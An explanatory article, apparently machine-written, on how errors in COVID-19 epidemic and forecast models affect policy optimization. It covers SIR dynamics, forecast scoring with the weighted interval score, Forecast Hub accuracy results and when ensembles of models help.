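# Optimizing decisions against flawed forecast models: lessons from pandemic modelling

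## Epidemic models, forecasts and the planners that use them

An epidemic model is a simplified mathematical description of how an infection spreads through a population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used such models to predict how many people would fall ill and to compare measures such as school closures and lockdowns before imposing them. In the second use, the model becomes part of a planner, because a person or program uses it to look for the measure with the best predicted outcome. What the model gets wrong then affects the choice, as well as what it gets right. COVID-19 is the best-documented case of this problem because researchers archived and scored millions of forecasts, and many teams optimized interventions against epidemic models.

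An official who can lock a country down for at most four weeks must choose when to start. Hospitals fail when too many people are ill at once, so the aim is to minimize the peak share of the population that is infectious on any one day. A lockdown that starts very early leaves almost everyone susceptible when it ends, so the epidemic grows back, while one that starts late lets the peak build up first. The official uses a program that simulates the epidemic once for each possible start date and returns the date with the lowest peak. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) solved this problem for the simplest standard model, with a limit of 28 days, and warned that a small error in timing can eliminate most of the benefit.

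Case counts and death records go into an epidemic model. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for the action or policy a model scores highest, then uses the model to choose a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and "lock down on 20 March whatever happens" is a very simple one. Officials carry out the chosen policy in a world that may not behave like the model.

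Errors can enter at every stage. Reports arrive late, so counts for the most recent days are too low. In a New Mexico chart from the US CDC's *Overview* of infectious disease modelling, COVID-19 visits to emergency departments seem to fall while they are actually rising. People also misreport what they do. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, cite a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found nearly 90% without one. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* attributes part of the difficulty in estimating how contagious the virus was to testing people with symptoms or at high risk instead of a random sample.

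The model then adds its own simplifications. The optimizer relies only on the model, so it cannot distinguish a date that is good from one that looks good because a parameter is wrong. Morris and colleagues list further practical problems: preparation takes an uncertain number of days, officials can adjust the strictness of a lockdown only coarsely, and compliance may fade. Measures can also change who gets tested and what gets reported, and therefore how the next batch of data is measured. Manski writes in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that data problems obscure the pandemic's past course and present state, and that predicting what a measure would do adds modelling problems.

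### The SIR model

The model behind the lockdown example sorts the population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infectious people, who have it and can pass it on, and recovered people, who can do neither. With S, I and R for the share of the population in each group, three equations give the speed at which the shares change:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI is the rate of new infections. It is a product because the model assumes that people mix at random, so meetings between susceptible and infectious people become more common as either group grows. The transmission rate β combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting is to pass on the infection. Infectious people recover at rate γ, so the average infection lasts 1/γ. A lockdown reduces β, which Morris and colleagues model by multiplying β by a factor between 0 and 1 only while the intervention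 lasts.

When everyone is susceptible, one infectious person infects β others a day for an average of 1/γ days. The product, R0 = β/γ, is the basic reproduction number. Morris and colleagues take R0 = 3 and γ = 1/14 per day as plausible for COVID-19, so a person stays infectious for two weeks and infects three others, on average.

Early in an epidemic, S is close to 1 and the second equation simplifies to dI/dt = (β − γ)I = γ(R0 − 1)I, so infections grow exponentially at rate γ(R0 − 1). With the values above, the rate is 1/7 per day, so infections double about every five days and grow 2.7-fold in a week. Growth slows as fewer people remain susceptible, and it stops when S has fallen to 1/R0, here one third. If nobody intervenes, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak.

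Errors in R0 compound quickly. Morris and colleagues cite estimates from 2 to 3.5. With γ held at 1/14, infections grow about 7-fold over four weeks of early growth if R0 is 2, and about 150-fold if it is 3.5.

Early case counts mostly show the growth rate, so they can't establish which values are right. A disease with R0 = 3 and a two-week infectious period grows at 1/7 per day, and so does one with R0 = 2 and a one-week infectious period. Both are within the ranges cited for COVID-19. Their curves are almost the same at first, but without controls, infections peak at 30% of the population for the first disease and 15% for the second. The early counts therefore give the program no basis for choosing which of the two epidemics to use when it searches for the best lockdown date.

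Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*. A large population at risk with a low reporting rate can produce the same case curve as a smaller one with a higher rate. Telling them apart takes other data, such as surveys that test blood for antibodies.

### Other kinds of model

SIR is a compartmental model, which means it tracks how many people are in each group but does not distinguish between people in the same group. Modellers extend it by adding groups, such as the "exposed" group in SEIR models for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine model that informed British decisions was an SEIR model that divided the population by age.

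Agent-based models simulate individuals, each with characteristics and contacts, and infection travels along the contacts. Because chance affects the outcome, modellers run the simulation many times and look at how the results vary. The widely used model from Imperial College London combined agent-based and compartmental parts, according to *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020).

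Statistical models, also called curve-fitting models, fit a mathematical curve to the counts so far without representing transmission. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute in Seattle, built a prominent one. Berger and colleagues warn that such models can produce wildly inappropriate projections because they leave out how the disease spreads. A fitted curve also has no transmission rate, β, for a planner to reduce, so a planner who wants to model a lockdown has to get its effect from another source.

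### Forecasts, scenario projections and intervention effects

A forecast gives probabilities for a future observation, such as hospital admissions in two weeks. Those probabilities are supposed to account for everything uncertain about the period, including what governments and the public will do. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, for example if 80% of older people took a vaccine, without giving the probability of those conditions. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the difference between unconditional and conditional prediction. It adds that projections can be combined into a forecast by choosing scenarios that together cover the main uncertainties, giving each a probability, and taking the weighted mixture.

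Forecasts usually look days or weeks ahead. Scenario projections cover months or years, over which behaviour and new variants become too uncertain to predict outright. The terms vary, however. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a "projection" in British government modelling assumes that present conditions continue, while a "scenario" changes them. Runge and colleagues would count both as scenario projections, since each depends on a stated assumption.

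The official deciding on a lockdown needs to know its intervention effect, which is the difference between the outcome with the lockdown and the outcome without it. This is easy to compute in a simulator. *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) runs a simulated epidemic twice with the same parameters, starting conditions and random seed, adds an intervention as small as one day of restricted movement to the second run, and compares the outcomes. The result is exact for the simulated epidemic, but whether it holds for a real one depends on whether the simulator represents the causes correctly. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) notes that epidemic models require strong assumptions to estimate such effects. An effect measured in one wave may also fail to carry over to the next, because earlier interventions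 have changed the situation.

The same epidemic model can produce both forecasts and counterfactuals. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), the forecasts assume that the measures in force on the forecast date continue, because nobody knew then which measures would follow. The counterfactual runs start from dates in autumn 2020 and replace the actual sequence of measures with alternatives.

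A forecast of next week's deaths can be compared with the deaths that occur, but scenario projections are harder to check. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) gives the example of an airline that projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel and then sees a rise of 3%. The projections differ from the actual earnings because travel did not rise by either assumed amount (scenario deviation), and because the model may have been wrong about what would follow if it had (model miscalibration). The two errors can cancel, which makes a bad model look good. Intervention effects are harder still to check, because a country either locks down on a given date or does not, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed.

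### The planner's problem

Planning theory has a standard way to write down a problem like the official's, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- The state is everything about the present that matters for the future. In the lockdown problem that is S, I and R, and how many days of lockdown are left.
- An action is what the planner can do at each step, such as lock down today or stay open.
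- The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Here it is the SIR equations run forward by one day.
- The reward is a number that scores each step, for instance minus the day's infections and minus the economic cost of a day's lockdown.
- A policy assigns an action to every state, such as "lock down once 2% of people are infectious".

The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total reward from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. This γ is not the recovery rate γ in the SIR equations. A discount factor of 0.99 per day means the planner looks roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 days ahead, a span called the effective horizon.

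The best achievable value V then satisfies an equation that most planning methods solve in one form or another:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The planner picks the action a that maximizes the average of today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state s′. It computes this average using the transition model P, which is its only source of predictions about the future.

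The official's goal of a low peak needs a small adjustment, because a peak is not a sum of daily values. The state must include the highest level of infection so far, and each day's reward is minus any increase in that maximum. Without discounting, the rewards add up to minus the total rise in that maximum.

Officials cannot see the true state of an epidemic, because infections go unnoticed, hospital admissions trail them, and deaths trail further behind. Memon and colleagues therefore treat an epidemic as a partly observed process, in which the planner sees only noisy signals and must base decisions on the history of those signals and past actions. They also include people's behaviour in the state, because a measure's effect depends mostly on how people respond to it.

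### Three layers of uncertainty

Berger and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within models, across models and about models. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, define the same layers more exactly, for climate policy. They treat a model as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. A planner who knows the correct distribution faces only risk, as in a game of dice. A planner who knows only that the correct distribution is among several candidates faces ambiguity. Misspecification is the worry that none of the candidates is correct.

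Brouwer and colleagues' work on Michigan illustrates the role of chance. Using data up to 1 November 2020, they projected about 60 COVID-19 deaths a day two weeks later. In fitting their model, they treated daily deaths as random draws around an expected number (a Poisson distribution). Even if 60 were exactly the right expected number, the count would still vary, falling between about 45 and 75 on 19 days out of 20. Their own 95% interval was wider, 37 to 100, because they built it by varying the parameters, which brings in the next layer of uncertainty.

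School closures are a clear example of ambiguity. By the end of April 2020, 191 countries had closed their schools nationwide, with little evidence on whether children were spreading the virus. Berger and colleagues set out three simple models a government might have considered. The first is based on influenza, which spreads mostly among children, so closing schools is very effective. The second is based on earlier coronavirus outbreaks, with minimal spread between children, so closing schools has no effect. In the third, closing schools helps in combination with other measures, but helps less over time. In their illustration, the best length of closure is 20 weeks under the first model, zero under the second and 10 under the third. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when models conflict in this way, but the rules give different answers.

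The clearest pandemic example of misspecification comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asked many modelling teams to make projections from shared assumptions. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, the Hub's evaluation, reports that unanticipated variants periodically invalidated those assumptions. Adding more teams would not have helped, because every team worked from the same premise about the virus, and no parameter values within that premise would have produced the new variant. The Hub did include some possible variants in its scenarios. Runge and colleagues count six of its first 17 rounds that combined a vaccination decision with an uncertainty, typically the properties of a variant, waning immunity or escape from immunity. Once modellers specify a possibility in this way, it becomes one candidate among several, and the uncertainty about it is ambiguity.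 Berger and colleagues describe misspecification, which remains, as uncertainty about the predictions of models that nobody has developed yet.

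## How accurate COVID-19 forecasts were

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week in a common format and archived them. More than 90 research groups contributed tens of millions of predictions, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022). Because the forecasts were recorded in advance, researchers could compare them with what happened and work out how wrong the models were and at what points in an epidemic they went wrong.

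### Scoring a forecast made of intervals

For deaths, teams sent the Hub a median and 11 intervals around it. The narrowest interval should contain the outcome 10% of the time, and the widest 98% of the time.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. If a team publishes a hundred 95% intervals, about 95 of them should contain the count that officials later report. Lower coverage means the team was overconfident. Coverage alone is a poor guide to quality, though, because a team can avoid overconfidence by publishing intervals too wide to be useful.

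The weighted interval score (WIS) therefore adds a cost for width. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to apply it to the Hub's forecasts. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

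The second term is zero when the outcome falls inside. The multiplier 2/α is 4 for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval, because outcomes outside a 95% interval ought to be rare. The WIS then combines K intervals with the error of the median m, where y is the outcome:

WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ ] / (K + ½)

Suppose a team forecasts next week's deaths in a state with a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 40 to 160, and 180 people die. The median is off by 80, which contributes 40. The 50% interval is 40 wide and misses by 60, so its score is 40 + 4 × 60 = 280, and its weight of 0.25 turns this into 70. The 95% interval is 120 wide and misses by 20, so its score is 120 + 40 × 20 = 920, which a weight of 0.025 turns into 23. The three contributions add up to 133, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 53.2. A second team with the same median but wider intervals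 would have done better that week, and worse in a quiet one:

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 80 to 120 | 60 to 140 |
| 95% interval | 40 to 160 | 0 to 200 |
| WIS if 110 people die | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| WIS if 180 people die | 53.2 | 42.0 |

The WIS is in the same units as the forecast, here deaths. If a team gave only the number 100, its WIS would equal its absolute error, or 80 in the bad week. The WIS is also a proper score, so a team cannot expect to improve its result by reporting a forecast it does not believe.

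Other proper scores can rank forecasts differently from the WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, when the outcome is 190. The second does better on the WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because it was nearer. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, because its wider spread gave 190 a higher probability. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, the second would have led to somewhat better preparation, since its pessimistic estimate was 128 beds and the first's was 118. Bracher and colleagues say the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single misguided forecast has severe consequences.

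Raw scores are hard to compare between teams because Texas has more deaths than Vermont and teams skipped different weeks. Evaluators therefore compare each pair of models on the forecasts that both made and average the ratios of their scores. They then scale the result so that the baseline, which forecasts that the latest weekly count will continue, scores 1. A relative WIS of 0.75 means 25% less error than the baseline. Forecasters still use the WIS. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater data, calls it the field's de facto standard.

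### Deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly reported deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over the 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Eighteen had a relative WIS below 1, meaning they had less error than a baseline that repeats last week's number. The Hub's own ensemble scored best, at 0.61, and the best model from a single team scored 0.63. Three of the 18 barely beat the baseline, scoring 0.98 or 0.99. The worst model had more than three times the baseline's error.

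The models' 95% intervals contained the actual outcome between 31% and 93% of the time, so every model was overconfident. For half of the models, the figure was below 80%, so a typical model's interval missed about one outcome in five, when it should have missed one in 20. The baseline's intervals contained 88% of outcomes, more than those of all but three other models.

The more accurate models were not always well calibrated. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's model had about a fifth less error than the baseline, but 41% of outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. A planner who prepares for the top of a 95% interval expects a worse outcome one time in 40. If half of the outcomes outside this model's intervals were above them, a worse outcome happened about one time in five.

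Error also grew with the horizon, and was about 76% higher for four-week forecasts than for one-week forecasts. The baseline deteriorated faster, with its average WIS nearly doubling from 35.8 to 70.1, so it was easier to beat at longer horizons. 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern using statistical tests. No team beat a simple time-series benchmark for deaths one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks.

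Cramer and colleagues report in their abstract that forecast error at 20 weeks was "three to five times" the error at one week, but in their results section that it was 2.9 to 4 times higher. The difference may come from the wording, since "4 times higher" can mean either four or five times as large. The narrower range is better to quote because it reports the measured scores directly, but it rests on the only two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Most of the extra error came from underprediction, because the models did not allow enough for the possibility that deaths would rise again. This matters when choosing measures for a whole season, because those measures are meant to prevent a later wave.

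### Cases

Forecasts of reported cases did worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million of them, submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. About 9.4 million were for counties, 280,000 for states and 5,000 for the whole country.

Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, and 11 did nationally. The paper's abstract says that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but neither count is a majority, and the discussion section says that few did. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, which used average percentage error instead of the WIS, supports the discussion section. About two-thirds of the case models it evaluated failed to beat a forecast of no change, and a third failed to beat a straight-line continuation of the trend.

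The prediction intervals were also far too narrow. Coverage of 95% intervals was as low as 23% for some teams, and only one team reached 90% at national, state and county level. That team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its coverage in the two hardest periods that followed is unknown.

During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, even the Hub ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals missed more than half of the outcomes across states and territories. After repeated failures of this kind, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, posted as Omicron spread, the reported number of cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

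Most teams also did worse, relative to the baseline, in small places than in large ones. Lopez and colleagues think chance is probably part of the reason, since a few infections can change the course of an outbreak in a small county. This is a problem for local officials, who need forecasts for their own area.

### Too low as waves rose, too high as they fell

The average scores don't show a regular pattern in the errors. If weekly deaths are at 100 in a growing wave and rise by half each week, the baseline forecast for four weeks later is still 100, but the actual count is about 500. If weekly deaths are at 100 after the peak and fall by a third each week, the forecast is again 100, but the actual count is about 20.

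Forecast models can extend a trend, which the baseline cannot, but they made errors in the same directions as the baseline. Cramer and colleagues examined four waves, in Louisiana in summer 2020, North Dakota in late 2020, Michigan in spring 2021 and Florida in summer 2021. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the bias was larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. In North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan at least 95% did, but the intervals were very wide.

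Cramer and colleagues chose these waves in hindsight, partly because they were unusually severe. They warn against judging models on turning points alone, because a model that predicted a surge every week would look good on such a selection. They report similar results across a larger number of waves, so the pattern does not depend on this selection.

Lopez and colleagues found that case forecasts erred in the same directions. They classified each week in each state as growth, peak, decline or trough, using estimates of how many people each infected person was infecting at the time. The weighted interval score is in units of cases, so large waves almost automatically produce large errors. To remove this effect, they fitted a regression of each team's score on the phase of the epidemic, controlling for the number of reported cases. For most teams, skill was still worst during growth and second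 worst during decline.

Forecasts were also tested on whether they got the direction of change right. A forecast counted as predicting an increase if it gave a probability of at least 75% that cases would rise above their latest level. Forecasts of an increase were more common at peaks, when growth was ending, than during growth. In many of the worst periods, the models predicted a possible or probable rise or fall, but a slower one than occurred.

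The baseline always predicts a flat trend, yet it beat most teams during periods of growth and decline. According to Lopez and colleagues, it did so only because its prediction intervals were wider. In those periods, a planner would have lost little by ignoring the teams' predicted trends and would have benefited from intervals that better reflected the uncertainty.

While a wave is growing, a forecast that is too low makes waiting look safer than it is. At the early growth rate in the SIR example, delaying a lockdown by one week means starting it with about 2.7 times as many infections. After the peak, a forecast that is too high makes measures that could end look necessary. Even if these errors average out over the year, planners are not protected, because they have to make decisions in the weeks when the errors are largest.

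Some of the overprediction may also have occurred because alarming forecasts led people to be more careful or governments to act, so that fewer people died than forecast. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback, but the scores cannot separate it from ordinary model error. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams assumed a particular course for both. Only 7 of the 28 death models included an explicit assumption that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

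### Europe, and why deaths were easier to forecast

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub repeated the exercise in 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models with the baseline and with the Hub's ensemble. The median relative WIS across the individual models' results was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. Forecasts performed well while the epidemic was stable and poorly at longer horizons around turning points, for example when behaviour or testing changed quickly. Models also differed widely in how well they handled new variants.

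In early 2021, COVID-19 measures in Germany and Poland changed little, which made forecasting easier than before. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, but the rebound in cases that the Alpha variant caused in March was still hard to predict, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

In Europe, too, case forecasts worsened more than death forecasts as the horizon lengthened. For cases, the ensemble's median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four, and its intervals became increasingly overconfident. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76, and coverage of the 95% intervals stayed close to 95% at every horizon. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to give more weight to death forecasts than to case forecasts beyond two weeks.

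Deaths were easier to forecast than cases partly because people who die of COVID-19 usually test positive first, so today's case count contains information about deaths in the coming weeks. Of the 28 death models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 24 used case data. Case forecasters had no comparable early signal. Researchers have tried using internet searches, medical claims, online surveys and wastewater, but Lopez and colleagues describe the gains as modest or mixed.

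The serial interval of COVID-19, the average time between the start of one person's symptoms and those of someone they infect, is typically less than a week. Cases a month from now therefore depend on several rounds of infection that have not happened yet, and a small error in the growth rate compounds with each round. A case forecast for more than two weeks ahead is accurate only if both transmission and testing stay stable throughout.

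Deaths also follow infections after delays that vary from person to person. A spike in infections produces a spike in cases, but the resulting deaths are spread over a longer period, so the death curve is smoother and easier to forecast. Death records were more consistent than case records, with fewer later corrections. Sherratt and colleagues add that vaccination, which spread gradually during their study, may have slowed changes in the death trend.

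The same delay is a disadvantage for planners, because a change in transmission takes weeks to show up in deaths. An accurate forecast of deaths can help a hospital prepare for patients who are already infected, but it comes late for deciding whether to impose a lockdown. Cases respond sooner and would be a better guide if forecasters could predict them reliably.

Data problems complicate all these scores. Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made around any count that officials later revised by more than 5%. This is fair for comparing models, but it probably makes the forecasts look better than they did to officials at the time, who had to use the unrevised figures. In the US case study, leaving out revised or anomalous counts made little difference to the results.

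### The claim that forecasting failed

Long before these evaluations appeared, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) argued that poor data, wrong assumptions and a narrow focus on COVID-19 had produced badly misleading predictions, and that governments had imposed harmful measures because of them. New York's governor had warned that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April 2020 it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. The paper also cited older failures, such as a forecast of 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when the eventual number was 457.

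Some of these examples are weaker than others. A low count after restrictions does not refute a scenario projection of what would happen without them. One reader commenting on a blog post about the dispute compared this kind of criticism to dismissing a doctor's advice to wear a seatbelt because the driver wore one and came to no harm. The Georgia projection is harder to defend this way because the state did reopen.

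Ioannidis and colleagues also suggested that extreme forecasts are more likely to be published or reported in the news. If so, officials who learn about forecasts from the press see a selection that exaggerates the danger. Their own table of failed hospital predictions has a similar weakness. It was drawn from news coverage of influential forecasts, so it cannot show how often forecasts failed. The forecasts in that table were all overestimates, whereas the death models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation generally lost more points for predicting too few deaths than for predicting too many.

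Taleb (2020), a risk theorist at New York University, objected to the whole basis of the argument because, in his view, pandemics are extremely fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the harm. He argued that a single best guess is therefore of little use, even if it turns out right, and that planners should look at how bad a pandemic could get. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers already work with full probability distributions, and that Taleb's evidence came from the 72 most noticed epidemics in history and left out countless small outbreaks. They conceded that drastic precautions may be right at first, but argued that a prolonged lockdown can do more harm than it prevents.

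*(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's website, accepted Taleb's point about single numbers but objected to treating the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's early model as representative of serious work. It also noted that Ioannidis had estimated in April 2020 that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 people in the US that season. More than 120,000 had died by the end of June. In the journal version of their article, Ioannidis and colleagues admitted that one author's forecasts had failed and wrote that criticizing a model is far easier than building one. They did not want governments to give up epidemic forecasting.

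The Hub's evaluation of death forecasts starts in late April, so its scores can't show whether the projections of March 2020 were reasonable. For the period the scores do cover, reliability depended on what was being forecast. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) judged the Hub's combined forecasts of deaths reliable at every horizon up to four weeks, which is difficult to reconcile with a general claim of failure. Lopez and colleagues were much closer to the critics on case forecasts, which they concluded were too unreliable for officials to use as their only indicator.

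## When combining models helps and when it does not

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined the forecasts of all eligible teams into an ensemble, which predicted deaths more accurately than any individual model. It did so even though about a third of the models did no better than the baseline and the models' prediction intervals were typically too narrow. Simple arithmetic explains part of this success and shows when combining models will achieve almost nothing.

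### The error of an average

Suppose several models forecast next month's deaths. Call one model's forecast xᵢ, the average of all the forecasts x̄, and the number of deaths that actually occur y. Each model's error has two parts, its distance from the average and the error of the average itself:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − y)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − y)

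Now take the mean of each term over all the models. The last term vanishes, because (x̄ − y) is the same for every model and the distances from the average, some positive and some negative, add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(x̄ − y)² = mean of (xᵢ − y)² − mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the mean squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Since variance is never negative, the averaged forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error, though it can be larger than that of the best member.

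If three models forecast 800, 1,000 and 1,500 deaths, their average is 1,100. Their spread is the mean of the squared differences from that average (300², 100² and 400²), or about 86,667.

| | 1,200 people die | 3,000 people die |
|---|---|---|
| Members' errors | −400, −200, +300 | −2,200, −2,000, −1,500 |
| Members' mean squared error | 96,667 | 3,696,667 |
| Spread around the average | 86,667 | 86,667 |
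| Squared error of the average | 10,000 | 3,610,000 |
| Share of error removed by averaging | 90% | 2% |

If 1,200 people die, two models were too low and one was too high, so their errors mostly cancel. The average misses by 100, less than any of the three models. If 3,000 people die, all three were far too low, so little cancels. The average misses by 1,900, and the planner would have done better using the most pessimistic model.

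The spread is the same in both columns because it depends only on the forecasts. Close agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may all share the same error.

Adding models does not remove a shared mistake either. Suppose the models' errors average zero over many forecasts and have the same variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The error of an average of n models then has variance

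σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the error variance to 55% of a single model's, and averaging forty reduces it to 51%. Adding more models would never bring it below 50%.

The CDC's *Behind the Model*, a guide to the agency's COVID-19 forecasts, describes two ways that models can come to share errors. All the teams may make similar assumptions about how easily the virus spreads, or they may all use a dataset that leaves out part of the population. In 2020 and 2021, models also generally predicted too few deaths while waves were rising, when officials most needed accurate forecasts. Averaging could do little to correct this shared error.

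### Combining probabilities

There is more than one way to average probabilistic forecasts. The linear opinion pool takes any number of deaths, say 120, and averages the models' probabilities of that many deaths or fewer. The Vincent average starts with a probability, say 5%, finds the number of deaths that each model gives a 5% chance of not exceeding, and averages those numbers.

The two methods differ most when the models' forecasts are narrow and far apart. Suppose model A forecasts about 100 deaths and model B about 200, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

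| | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| Model B | 200 | 180 to 220 |
| Linear opinion pool | 150 | 84 to 216 |
| Vincent average | 150 | 130 to 170 |

The linear opinion pool keeps the disagreement by putting half of its probability near 100 and half near 200, so its interval covers most of what either model predicts. The Vincent average puts 95% of its probability between 130 and 170, a range to which each model assigns a probability of about 0.1%. A hospital manager looking only at the median would prepare for 150 deaths under either method, although neither model predicts that number.

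Which method is better depends on why the models disagree. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton et al., 2023) explains that the linear opinion pool treats the models as different hypotheses, while the Vincent average treats them as imperfect estimates of one underlying distribution and so averages out most of their differences as noise. If models A and B make different assumptions about a new variant, one of them may be right, so the pool is safer. If they are the same model fitted to two small samples, the truth probably lies between them, which favours the Vincent average.

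Because pooling widens forecast intervals, it tends to make them too wide when the individual models' intervals are already wide enough. COVID-19 models gave intervals that were too narrow, so the extra width was usually an improvement.

### Medians and weights

A single bad submission can distort a plain average. If the third team in the earlier example typed 15,000 instead of 1,500, the average would jump from 1,100 to 5,600, while the median would stay at 1,000. The CDC's current COVID-19 ensemble uses the median for every quantile. This method is a variant of the Vincent average, so it also discards much of the disagreement between models.

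An ensemble can also be trained to give more weight to models that have done well recently, whereas an untrained ensemble treats all models alike. Training works only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, ran the experiments that informed the Forecast Hub's choice. They found that any method had to cope with some forecasts that did not line up with the reported data and with a ranking of teams that kept changing.

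*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026), a paper on influenza, cites earlier findings that trained ensembles did well for COVID-19 deaths, where some teams consistently forecast well. They were less accurate for cases, where a team's skill varied from week to week.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub switched to a weighted ensemble for deaths in November 2021. Each week it took the ten models with the lowest weighted interval score (WIS) over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. Twelve weeks is a short record and may cover only one phase of an epidemic, so a model that did well while deaths were falling may not forecast well when they start to rise.

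### The ensemble against its members

The Hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61 on deaths and was better calibrated than most of its members. Its 95% intervals contained about 90% of outcomes. Only one individual model, UMass-MechBayes, also came within five percentage points of 95%.

Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models on each of about 17,000 combinations of place, week and horizon. The ensemble was the only model in the top half more than 75% of the time. Every model made the best forecast at least once, but the ensemble did so less often than any other. Forecasters submitted death forecasts from an average of 41 models a week during the first ten months of 2021, and with so many models, one will usually be closer to the outcome than the ensemble, which lies near the middle of the group.

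Unlike the ensemble, JHUAPL-BUCKY and PSI-DRAFT often ranked in the top or bottom quarter and less often in between, because their forecasts were frequently overconfident. A planner who has to act every week will generally prefer the ensemble, because one very bad forecast can do more harm than several excellent ones prevent.

The ensemble performed worst in the winter wave of 2020–21. The average error of its one-week-ahead forecasts peaked in the second week of January, when 9 of 26 other models did better. Its four-week-ahead forecasts were worst in early December, when 15 of 26 did better. If all the models err in the same direction, about half of them will be closer to the outcome than their median is. The December result is roughly what a shared error would produce, although the weighted interval score (WIS) also depends on the width of the intervals. Officials could not have switched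 to the 15 better models, because nobody knew in advance which they would be.

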